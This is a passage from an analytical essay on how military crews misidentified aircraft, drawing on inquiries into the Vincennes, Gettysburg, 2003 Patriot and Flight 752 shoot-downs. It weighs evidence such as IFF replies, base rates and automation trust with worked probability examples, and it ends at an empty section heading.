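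When the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both civil and military aircraft, Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. About three minutes later, one of the ship's guns jammed. The ship, moving at 30 knots, turned so sharply to keep its other gun pointed at the boats that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the control room. Intelligence reports had warned of an Iranian attack over the 4 July weekend, and at least one Iranian F-14 fighter had moved to Bandar Abbas in late June.

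The table gives times in UTC and distances from the ship in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Time | What the recordings show | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | aircraft 47 miles away at 900 feet | labelled it "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | reported a military IFF reply and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | told headquarters the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
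| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | held fire |
| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet | began to report a descent soon afterwards |
| 06:54:05 | 12 miles at the start of the minute, 12,370 feet | captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | first missile hit |

About seven minutes passed between detection and the decision to fire. The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible air threat only about 3 minutes 40 seconds before deciding, and he spent most of that time dealing with the boats.

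### The reply from the airfield

The airliner's transponder replied only in mode III, the mode that civil aircraft use, with the code the control tower had assigned. Vincennes's main system recorded that code from take-off until the missile hit. But the ship's identification supervisor had a separate IFF display, which showed replies only from within a range gate, a span of distances that the operator selected. The supervisor selected the aircraft as it left the runway, which placed the gate over Bandar Abbas. The gate did not move with the aircraft, and the supervisor left it there for almost 90 seconds.

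That day's weather trapped radio waves in a layer of air near the sea, so signals travelled unusually far. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have replied to the ship's identification signal. The supervisor saw a reply in mode II, a military mode, with code 1100, which US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty could not establish which aircraft had sent it. By the time the supervisor announced a possible F-14, the airliner was about 13 miles closer to the ship than the airfield was.

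The reply was probably genuine, but the supervisor attached it to another aircraft's track. After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who helped maintain the air picture, challenged the aircraft again and got only a mode III reply. If an F-14 that had replied once in mode II would do so again nine times out of ten, this result was about ten times as likely from an aircraft without mode II as from an F-14. Nobody withdrew the "F-14" label, and an operator attached it to the symbol on the large display in front of the captain.

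The other evidence that seemed to confirm an F-14 was also weak. Several operators thought the ship's signals intelligence room had reported one. Fogarty believed it probably had, but the operator there denied it. Two more people later testified that they had seen the mode II reply themselves, although the main system had no such reply for that track.

### The timetable, the traffic and the unanswered warnings

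The supervisor also checked a timetable of civil flights when the track first appeared. Flight 655 was due to leave at 06:20 UTC and left at 06:47. Crowe later listed this 27-minute delay among the reasons the aircraft looked threatening, but a late departure is weak evidence that an aircraft is not an airliner. Fogarty's list of that Sunday's civil flights shows no other departure from Bandar Abbas until 12:40 local time, more than two hours later. Unless the crew had already seen Flight 655 leave, they could tell from the timetable that an airliner was overdue.

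The list has ten civil departures for the whole day. Iranian F-14s had flown one patrol a day from Bandar Abbas over the previous eight days, and in early June fighters there had flown in pairs on nearly two patrols a day. By these figures, a departure was roughly three times as likely to be an airliner as a fighter patrol. The crew had reasons to think a fighter more likely than this, because the F-14 patrols of the previous two days had begun at about 07:00, close to the time of this take-off, and Iranian fighters had taken off during a naval battle in April.

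Recent experience suggested a very different base rate. In the month before the shoot-down, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to airliners. But crews challenge aircraft that already look suspicious, and more than 1,000 civil flights a week crossed the region, nearly all unchallenged.

The aircraft's silence on the radio influenced everyone who judged it. Vincennes sent warnings on both the military and the civil distress frequencies and got no answer. Silence on the military frequency was almost no help in identifying the aircraft, because the task force had told arriving ships in its own briefing that commercial aircraft would not answer there. An airliner could have answered on the civil frequency, but Fogarty concluded that the pilot was probably not listening to it, since a crew climbing out of Bandar Abbas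 had to talk to two control centres. A pilot who did hear the warnings might not have realized they were meant for his aircraft, because Vincennes gave its course, speed and position but not its transponder code.

Vincennes detected no radar signals from the approaching aircraft, but this was just as ambiguous. An F-14 can fly with its radar off, and the ship was unlikely to detect the airliner's weather radar because the beam was narrow and pointed upwards as the aircraft climbed.

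### The reported descent

The captain received correct ranges and altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator began to report that it was descending. Crist writes that the coordinator reported a loss of 1,000 feet per mile and increasing speed. The recordings show that the aircraft was climbing steadily at about 380 knots. Two separate measurements support this. The ship's radar measured the aircraft at 13,500 feet when the missile hit, and the aircraft's transponder had reported 12,900 feet a moment earlier.

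Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had confused range with altitude, or had called out ranges that listeners took for altitudes. The reported rate of descent fits this explanation well, because someone who hears "twelve, eleven, ten" as thousands of feet instead of miles would think the aircraft was losing 1,000 feet per mile. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away.

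Navy medical specialists proposed a psychological explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress who is already convinced of a story unconsciously distorts new data to fit it. The two explanations are compatible, since someone convinced that an F-14 was attacking would more easily accept a misread number.

The recordings also show how an operator could have confused two tracks. Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474, then adopted the number 4131 from another ship over the data link. At 06:51 a British destroyer used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, and a minute later an operator on Vincennes opened that track for five seconds. It showed a speed of 448 knots. The identification supervisor later remembered the airliner flying at 445 knots, about 65 knots faster than it did. Fogarty found that the data link had never given the airliner's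 number to two aircraft at once, but an operator could still have called up the old number. No recording shows the people who reported the descent looking at the wrong track, so the similar speeds may be a coincidence.

Crowe noted that three other crew members supported the coordinator's belief but might not have reached it independently, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Suppose an operator who looks at a correct altitude display mistakes a climb for a descent once in 50 looks (an invented rate). Four people looking separately will all make the mistake once in 50 × 50 × 50 × 50, or 6.25 million, cases. If one person looks and three repeat what they hear, all four will be wrong once in 50 cases. Four reports that a climbing aircraft is descending are therefore strong evidence of a shared source.

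One radar operator testified to hearing that the aircraft had dropped by 5,000 or 6,000 feet, but that operator's console had no altitude display. Several others remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet. The recordings show the airliner descending through that height only after the missile had hit it, so some of these memories probably came from watching it fall.

The captain's adviser on air warfare had a display that could have shown at a glance whether the aircraft was descending. Crist criticized this officer for passing on the descent as fact without looking. The officer told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" who had been reliable before. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, since the officer gave correct automated data too little weight. The second channel, a chain of spoken reports, made the decision worse. Fogarty concluded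 that Vincennes might not have fired if the captain had used the combat system as the only source of information.

### What USS Sides concluded

The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles from Vincennes, tracked the same aircraft and heard Vincennes call it an F-14. Its operators saw that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civil IFF reply. Two of them recalled identifying it as a "Haj flight", the crews' nickname for this regular service, and one said they had told the officer directing the ship's weapons. That officer did not remember hearing it. Another witness described growing excitement and shouting in the control room about a commercial aircraft.

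The captain of Sides judged that the aircraft was not a threat and turned to an Iranian patrol plane instead. The reasons given in the US Department of Defense report are that the aircraft would not pass close to Sides, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, nobody had detected a radar signal from the aircraft, and earlier flights of this kind had been harmless. All four could have been true of an F-14, so the captain reached the right decision without having to determine what the aircraft was.

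The case of Sides shows that a crew could read the available data correctly in the same few minutes. It is weaker evidence that Vincennes's crew should have done so, because Sides was not fighting the boats and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Sides's crew also gave their accounts after learning that the aircraft had been an airliner, and Fogarty had no recordings from Sides to check them against. Fogarty's timeline records no message from Sides telling Vincennes that the aircraft might be civilian. Sides did broadcast the last warning on the civil frequency and, unlike Vincennes, included the transponder code.

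### Did the F-14 label matter?

Crowe argued that without the label, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. He also denied that the mode II reading was a critical error, because an attacker could use a civil mode or none at all. In April, Iranian fighters that threatened American ships had sent no IFF replies all day.

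Some of the evidence supports Crowe. Rogers held fire at 20 miles even though the aircraft was labeled an F-14, because no radar signal matched one. Fogarty lists 16 considerations behind the final decision, and most of them would have applied to any unidentified aircraft from Bandar Abbas: it was closing on a steady bearing, did not answer, and might be on a suicide mission, and an Iraqi missile attack had hit USS Stark the year before.

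But the assumed-enemy label cannot explain why the ship fired on this aircraft, because a standing order applied it to every track that originated in Iran, including all the day's airliners. Three of the 16 considerations singled out Flight 655 only if the aircraft was an F-14: the mode II code, the missiles an F-14 could carry, and an F-14's ability to approach with its radar off. That ability allowed the crew to explain away the missing radar signal, which had made Rogers wait.

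The label also influenced later evidence. According to Fogarty, the mode II report convinced the coordinator and the supervisor that the aircraft was an F-14, and this conviction led to the coordinator's distorted reports. Vincennes passed the identification to the task force commander, who could not check it but gave it as one reason for agreeing to the engagement. When one officer stood and called out "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft), Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement and the engagement continued.

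The sequence of events suggests that the label made firing more likely, because it gave the crew a reason to discount the missing radar signal and probably helped to produce the reports of descent. Crowe may still be right that the crew would have shot down an unlabelled aircraft too, given the gun battle and the short time. But Crist ordered a correction to the rule that labelled "all" tracks from Iran as assumed enemies, which suggests that the default Crowe relied on was part of the problem.

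### Criticism of the inquiry and changes to the displays

Fogarty concluded that no American had been negligent and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Later critics questioned how the battle had begun. David Carlson, who had commanded Sides, wrote in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1989 that Vincennes's captain had already been behaving aggressively in the weeks before. In 1992 *Newsweek* and ABC News accused the Navy of concealing that Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters. The declassified findings state that the ship entered those waters during the gun battle, but the executive summary omits this. The battle is relevant to identification because it was a main reason for expecting an air attack, but Fogarty treated it mostly as background.

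Fogarty also served on the staff of the command whose operation was under investigation. The investigators also lacked the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, which Iran did not supply. Engineers could not extract data from the consoles of the captain and the two officers advising him, so investigators knew what the radar had measured but not what these three people had looked at.

The proposed equipment changes followed closely from the errors. The large displays could not show altitude in real time, so Fogarty asked the Navy to consider adding it, which would let everyone in the room check a spoken report. Crowe wanted the displays to show "ascending" or "descending" beside a track and to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also asked for an IFF setting that would automatically move the range gate with the selected aircraft, which would address the original mistake.

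### Gettysburg and the missing signs of a friend

In December 2024 Gettysburg directed air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The group had just launched its first strikes on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, who responded with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the crews expected. Hours later, Gettysburg's crew mistook two F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired one SM-2 missile at each. The two people in the first jet survived by ejecting before it was hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

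The command investigation found that the firing took place between 23:25 and 23:26 UTC on 21 December, about 2:25 a.m. on 22 December in the Red Sea, as Seck (2025) reports in *Five minutes of chaos*. The defence news site TWZ gives a time shortly before 2 a.m. in *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

The Navy's official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up when they see a mistake) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the group. It does not mention faulty equipment, but passages of the full investigation quoted by journalists describe faults in most of the channels that should have identified the jets.

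IFF gave the most trouble. According to TWZ, its replies sometimes appeared late on the display, its newest encrypted mode sometimes did not appear at all, and the system sometimes failed to match replies to the tracks that the ships shared. Link 16, the data link that friendly aircraft use to broadcast their position and identity, had also deteriorated. These broadcasts let a ship recognize friendly aircraft without IFF. Seck writes that the link was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. that evening. It was working again before the shooting, but the report still listed the position broadcasts among the ship's deficiencies.

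Gettysburg had also reduced its main radar's coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing. An E-2D aircraft, which provides airborne radar surveillance for the group, was having trouble with its radar.

The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new watch had taken over while the jets were returning and that nobody had told them about the IFF fault. The crew also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. The two jets therefore appeared as "unknown", and the crew did not question the absence of friendly signals.

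An example with invented numbers shows how far a crew can misjudge a contact if it overestimates how reliably friendly aircraft appear on IFF and Link 16. Suppose there are ten friendly aircraft in the air for every enemy missile, no missile sends a friendly signal, and the crew believes that only 1% of friendly aircraft are missing from each channel. Silence on either channel is then 100 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly aircraft. If the two failures are independent, silence on both gives odds of 0.1 × 100 × 100, or 1,000 to 1, that the contact is a missile. If half of friendly aircraft are actually missing from each channel, and the failures are still independent, the odds are only 0.1 × 2 × 2, or 0.4 to 1, which is a probability of about 29%. If a single fault removes the same half from both channels, the second silence adds no information and the probability falls to about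 17%.

The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed was even more dangerous. It gave the crew almost no reason to think a track near the carrier was friendly, so weak evidence was enough to identify it as an enemy.

### The evidence against firing and the calls to stop

Investigators did not accept faulty equipment as an excuse. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that watchstanders across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The Washington Times also cites "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly.

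According to the accounts, the jets were returning to their own carrier, whose crew was expecting them. The first was configured as a tanker and had just refuelled the second. TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser* called the mistake puzzling because a refuelling flight is slow and predictable, and because Gettysburg had far better networking and sensor fusion than Vincennes. The jets' movement may still have looked ambiguous, since an aircraft landing on a carrier descends towards the ship, much as an anti-ship missile might.

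At 23:25 a military lawyer on the group's staff noticed friendly "blue tracks" where the display had shown a cruise missile. Somebody then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Seck reports that the battle watch captain, the duty officer on the staff, did not order a halt for almost five minutes. The ship had launched both missiles within about a minute, so the order came too late to save either jet. Correct evidence about the first jet could have protected the second only if it had reached the people firing within seconds. According to TWZ, the ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigation found that the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot, according to Task & Purpose.

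The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships too. Officials told reporters that they had worked with contractors to fix it, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the incident and had started 15 training initiatives.

### Misread data and broken channels

The two failures need different remedies, because the crew of Vincennes misread or ignored accurate data from their main sensors, while the crew of Gettysburg assumed that several degraded channels were sound. A more accurate radar would have done little for Vincennes, whose radar already showed the climb, but a clear altitude display or a quick check of the adviser's console might have exposed the false report. The Gettysburg crew would have seen the same blank if they had checked the IFF display again. They needed to know that the equipment was failing, and they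 needed evidence that did not depend on it, such as the carrier's list of aircraft still in the air.

Another sensor would not necessarily have helped either crew. The Vincennes crew heard several voices that seemed to confirm one another but probably had one source. The Gettysburg crew had two ways to recognize a friendly aircraft, but faults could cause both to miss it. Both crews also expected an attack, which made the remaining evidence look more conclusive than it was.

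The two cases also differ in time pressure, which affects the remedy. Vincennes's adviser could have checked the altitude in a second or two, while the aircraft was still more than a minute from the ship. Gettysburg's crew would have had to ask another ship about a supposed cruise missile close to the carrier, and Gettysburg had operated with its group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Such a check is much easier if the crews have agreed on it and practised it beforehand.

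### What inquiries cannot show

Because investigators start from a failure, an inquiry can show how an error happened but not how often the same conditions lead to the right answer. Fogarty's count of 150 challenges gives rare information about other encounters, but it does not show how many of the challenged aircraft were not fired on even though they ignored warnings, flew off the centre of an air route or were wrongly reported as descending. Without those numbers, nobody can calculate how much each of these signs should have raised the crew's suspicion.

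The Gettysburg case has the same problem. The IFF fault existed across the fleet, and more than 30 US surface warships took part in the fighting in the region. To measure how much the fault increased the risk, investigators would need to compare misidentifications on ships with and without it, including those that crews corrected before firing. Such near misses rarely leave a public record. Central Command's first statement mentioned only the jet that Gettysburg had destroyed, and the investigation later revealed the near miss and the third aircraft that the ship had tracked.

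An inquiry cannot rerun an event with one cause removed. Crowe, Crist and Fogarty had the same recordings and testimony, but Crowe thought it unlikely that the reported descent had settled the captain's decision, while Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Fogarty wrote only that the coordinator's reports could have influenced the launch. Contrary evidence, such as an altitude reading or a friendly symbol, also stands out more to investigators who already know what the aircraft was than it did to the crew, who saw it among dozens of other signals.

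The Navy redacted many of the conclusions in its published report on the more recent case, the shoot-down by the Gettysburg, so readers cannot fully trace how the investigators weighed equipment faults against human mistakes.

An inquiry into a false hostile identification does not measure how often crews miss real threats. A rule requiring Vincennes's crew to confirm every altitude report, or Gettysburg's crew to confirm every unknown track with the carrier, would probably have prevented these shoot-downs. Whether it would also have let a real missile through on another occasion depends on how long the check takes and how often it is wrong, which neither investigation measured.

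## Inquiries into shoot-downs by ground-based air defence

A missile battery on land may have two people in a van and a weak link to headquarters, whereas a cruiser's control room has many people at separate screens. The battery's crew therefore depends more on the software's label for a track. US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and an Iranian missile unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Investigators in all three cases concluded that evidence against the label existed or would soon have appeared.

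### The Tornado and the missile criteria

Late on 22 March 2003, the Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet and killed both crew members. The battery had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its screen showed a track heading straight for the battery, marked with the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions. The battery's crew interrogated the track by IFF, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

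A Royal Air Force board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence summarized in 2004, traced the Tornado's misidentification as an anti-radiation missile to the criteria in Patriot's software. Patriot recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

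Broad criteria match more kinds of missile but also more aircraft. Suppose narrow criteria match 95% of the missiles Iraq could fire and one descending jet in 10,000, while broad criteria match 99% of the missiles and one jet in 100 (the rates are invented). A missile is then 9,500 times as likely as a descending jet to match the narrow criteria, but only 99 times as likely to match the broad ones.

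The missile classification also depended on a short stretch of the flight. *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) gives a timeline in which the battery detected the Tornado when it returned to Kuwaiti airspace, but the software classified it as a missile only when it began to descend. This fits the board's finding that, if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

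It is less certain that the crew could have delayed. According to the board, they had about one minute to decide. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, puts the time at less than 10 seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two figures may measure different intervals, such as the time until the supposed missile would arrive and the time the crew actually took. A real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the battery's radar, so the value of waiting depends on which figure is closer to the time available. The board's summary doesn't estimate how long the crew could safely have waited.

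### Why no other channel corrected the label

The missing IFF reply could count twice, since it was one of the software's criteria and also looked to the crew like confirmation of the software's label. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault the two airmen did not know about, most likely a failed power supply.

Earlier checks had not revealed a problem with the Tornado's IFF. Ground crew tested the encrypted mode 4 before the engines started, and it worked. A British missile unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft did not report the Tornado or log a fault. The navigator checked the switches at the right times, but a correct switch setting doesn't show that the set is transmitting. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission.

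The battery's mode 4 interrogator worked throughout, but nobody had loaded the codes for mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. The board concluded that this made the accident more likely. How much more likely depends on what had failed in the Tornado. A mode 1 reply might have saved the aircraft if only the encrypted part of its transponder had failed. But if the power failure disabled the whole transponder, it would not have answered in mode 1 either, and the two modes would have been a single channel. The board's summary doesn't establish which failure occurred.

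Other units would have been the crew's best source of independent evidence, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery, and they could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that seeing it would have made them more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The missing equipment may also explain why they never received the mode 1 codes, in which case it weakened both the IFF check and the crew's access to evidence from other units.

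The Tornado followed the published speeds and heights for its return, but the planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries, which removed another safeguard. There was a separate procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but it could not help a crew who thought theirs was working. The senior commander who reviewed the findings therefore recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and also wanted the Tornado's cockpit warning to respond to every type of IFF failure. Either measure might have exposed the fault before the aircraft reached the battery.

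### The F/A-18 and the launchers on standby

After the Tornado was lost, commanders added a second check, which also failed. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders kept the automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby. The system could then still select a target, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

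The software later displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare to fire and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

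Under the standby rule, the same action prepared a launcher and authorized it to fire. The rule delayed the shot but gave no one new evidence about the track. A check with another radar might have shown that no missile was there.

Public accounts disagree about what the software got wrong. Hawley's 2007 report describes the F/A-18 itself as misclassified, and the Defense Science Board gives a similar description. In the 2017 account, the track did not correspond to any real object. The interceptor's own seeker, used for the last part of its flight, searched for the missile and found the fighter, which happened to be nearby. The difference affects the remedy. An IFF reply could have exposed the mistake if the track was the aircraft. If the track was only interference, an interrogation would have correctly found no friendly aircraft at that position, which would have seemed to support the missile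 label. The 2017 account is more detailed, but it is a personal recollection, and the Army's inquiry reports are classified.

The Army's board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that the crew did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controls when Patriot units may fire, then barred them from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that permission. The restriction protected friendly aircraft but made Patriot units much more likely to fail to engage hostile targets. It did no harm in practice, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

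### 41,000 sorties and nine missiles

The Defense Science Board reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, which is the source of the ratio of 4,000 friends per enemy in the base-rate calculation. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were up to 41,000 × 60, or about 2.5 million, occasions on which a unit could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a threat. The real number was lower because no unit could see every flight, but if it was close to that, two shoot-downs correspond to an error rate of around one in a million.

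The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF worked badly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and the board's members were puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. Patriot, the Aegis ships and the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft also lacked the links and track matching they needed to share one reliable air picture. A battery could therefore be "very much alone", connected only to its own battalion, and sometimes only by a weak link.

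The remaining shortfall was Patriot's operating philosophy and the displays and software built around it. The system was largely automatic, and the Army trained operators to trust it. This makes sense in a heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up with the number of targets, but it worked poorly when most aircraft in the sky were friendly. The board recommended giving operators more control, fixing mode 4 and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft.

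In a third incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile system. Better software for classifying aircraft or more control for Patriot operators would not have prevented the attack, but a shared picture of friendly positions might have.

### How crews learned to trust the label

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked for help with what he called "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He already had the details of the shoot-downs and wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where they were almost inevitable. Hawley's team read documents from the official inquiries, interviewed staff and watched crews train.

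The team found that operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software sometimes put tracks in the wrong category. Developers did not fully correct this in later versions. Operator training and tactical procedures did not include information about it, so crews could go on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors but never tested whether they could.

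Training made such compensation less likely. The prevailing approach, as Hawley quotes it, meant reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills and were considered ready for combat if they passed them. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key positions. An operator with this background would have had little reason to doubt a label and little practice in finding evidence against it.

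One of the contractor's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have tolerated a high risk of error. Patriot worked in lower and more crowded airspace, where confusing objects were much more common. The Army advised against using automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984, but confidence in the mode grew after the 1991 Gulf War.

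Hawley's best-known figure is that 18% of engagements by US Patriot units in 2003 (two of 11) hit friendly aircraft. This is a poor measure of how well the software classified aircraft. With only 11 cases, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The percentage also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If the same two mistakes had occurred alongside 90 successful engagements instead of nine, it would have been about 2%. The 18% is more useful to a commander judging how far to trust a decision to fire than to a pilot, who would be better served by the rate per friendly sortie, which was one shoot-down in 20,500.

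The British board, the Defense Science Board and Hawley all criticized the way crews had learned to trust Patriot, but their findings were not fully independent. The British and American investigators exchanged information, the science board received briefings on the Army's inquiry, and Hawley's team read the inquiry documents. Hawley also had a personal stake, because he had warned of the dangers of such automation in an unpublished 1992 paper. That paper still supports the explanation, because it predates the shoot-downs and can't be a product of hindsight.

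### What changed after 2003

The Army developed new Patriot software to correct many of the faults the war had exposed, and tested it in 2006. It also tried out a battalion-level fire coordination centre, similar in concept to the control room of an Aegis cruiser. The centre was meant to replace the two people in a van who had conducted engagements.

During the test, simulated shoot-downs of friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. Units dropped tracks, matched them wrongly and lost network connections, as they had in Iraq. But the Army had not trained the test crews well enough, so the results cannot show how much of the problem lay in the software rather than its use. The official evaluators concluded that operators needed more training for the new version than the Army's standard provided.

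By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to firing decisions and put situations like those of 2003 into its training. Instructors taught operators how to query the system about a track's classification. The Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot shots.

Training was still not much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar errors continued to appear in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Drawing on more than 35 years of work on air defence, Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls. The account gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so it does not show how much they helped.

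### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

At about 02:00 on 8 January 2020, Iran fired around 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American and allied troops. Expecting retaliation, it had moved mobile air defence units to positions around Tehran, but it kept the airspace over the city open. Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran's international airport at 06:12. A unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps mistook the Boeing 737 for a cruise missile and fired two missiles at it, killing all 176 people on board.

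The unit that shot down Flight PS752 was a Tor-M1, a vehicle that carries its own radars and short-range missiles. The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) found that the crew had not properly realigned the vehicle with north after moving it. Every direction on the operator's display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees.

| | True value | What the operator saw |
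|---|---|---|
| Direction of the aircraft from the unit | 143°, roughly southeast | 250°, roughly west-southwest |
| Course of the aircraft | 309°, roughly northwest | 52°, roughly northeast |

The first row fits the stated error, since 143 + 107 = 250. The second is slightly off, since 309 + 107 = 416, which is 56 degrees after subtracting 360. Janes (2020) noticed that the map in the Iranian report gives 56 degrees, while the text gives 52. The four-degree difference is too small to affect the explanation. With either figure, an airliner leaving Tehran would have looked like an object approaching the city from the direction of Iraq.

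The next table follows the Iranian investigators' times, which they considered accurate to within three seconds.

| Seconds after detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | the unit detected the aircraft |
| 25 | the operator tried to report the target to the coordination centre |
| 45 | the operator fired the first missile |
| 63 | the first missile's fuse activated |
| 75 | the operator fired the second missile |
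| 267 | the aircraft hit the ground |

The operator's message did not get through. The unit's procedures did not allow an operator to fire without reaching the centre, but this one fired 20 seconds after trying to report. The rule depended on the operator obeying it, and neither Iran nor Canada describes a mechanism that would have blocked an unapproved launch.

The operator would have had little time if the target had been a missile. A Tor-M1 can hit targets 12 to 16 kilometres away, and a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 12 kilometres in 48 seconds. The Guard's aerospace commander, Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said the operator had only 10 seconds to decide. He may have meant the final decision, because 45 seconds passed between detection and the first launch.

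### Evidence that the wrong bearing did not affect

In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of civil servants used public sources and classified intelligence to assess Iran's account. They agreed that the air defence unit had probably been misaligned and that its operator had probably misidentified the airliner. They put the misalignment at 105 degrees, as Iran's final report of March 2021 had. But they concluded that misalignment alone should not have led to the launch, because the aircraft could still have been identified from other evidence.

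The misalignment rotated the whole radar picture but did not change a target's speed or height. Flight 752 was climbing after take-off, and a cruise missile approaching its target would not normally climb that way. The Canadian team could not establish how precisely this Tor-M1 displayed altitude, so they could not tell how obvious the climb would have been.

IFF may not have helped identify Flight 752. The airliner's transponder was working and air traffic control was receiving its signals, but Russian interrogators of the kind fitted to some Tor-M1s use a different radio band from civil transponders. If this unit had such an interrogator, neither an airliner nor a cruise missile would have replied, so the lack of a reply would have done almost nothing to distinguish them (a likelihood ratio of about one). The vehicle may also have had a television camera, which might have picked up the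 airliner's flashing lights in the dark, although lights near the horizon could have made them hard to see.

Some countries with older missile systems mark civil air routes on the radar screen by hand. The markings give the operator a useful check when the display is correctly aligned. On this misaligned display, however, the airliner would have appeared away from its marked route, which would have reinforced the mistake. The misalignment would have been a common-cause error affecting both the map and the radar.

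The operator also expected an attack. Hajizadeh said that the air defence network had warned units of incoming cruise missiles several times that night. A target that seemed to come from Iraq fitted those warnings. But 21 airliners had landed at the airport since midnight and nine had taken off, so a new track nearby could well have been ordinary traffic.

The military coordination centre could have provided the strongest evidence of Flight 752's identity. According to Iran, the military had approved the flight's departure in advance to prevent misidentification, and civil controllers were sending radar data to the centre. This information could help only if it reached the operator, and the Government of Canada found no evidence showing whether anyone had passed the flight's details to the operator's unit.

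### Missed chances and disputed explanations

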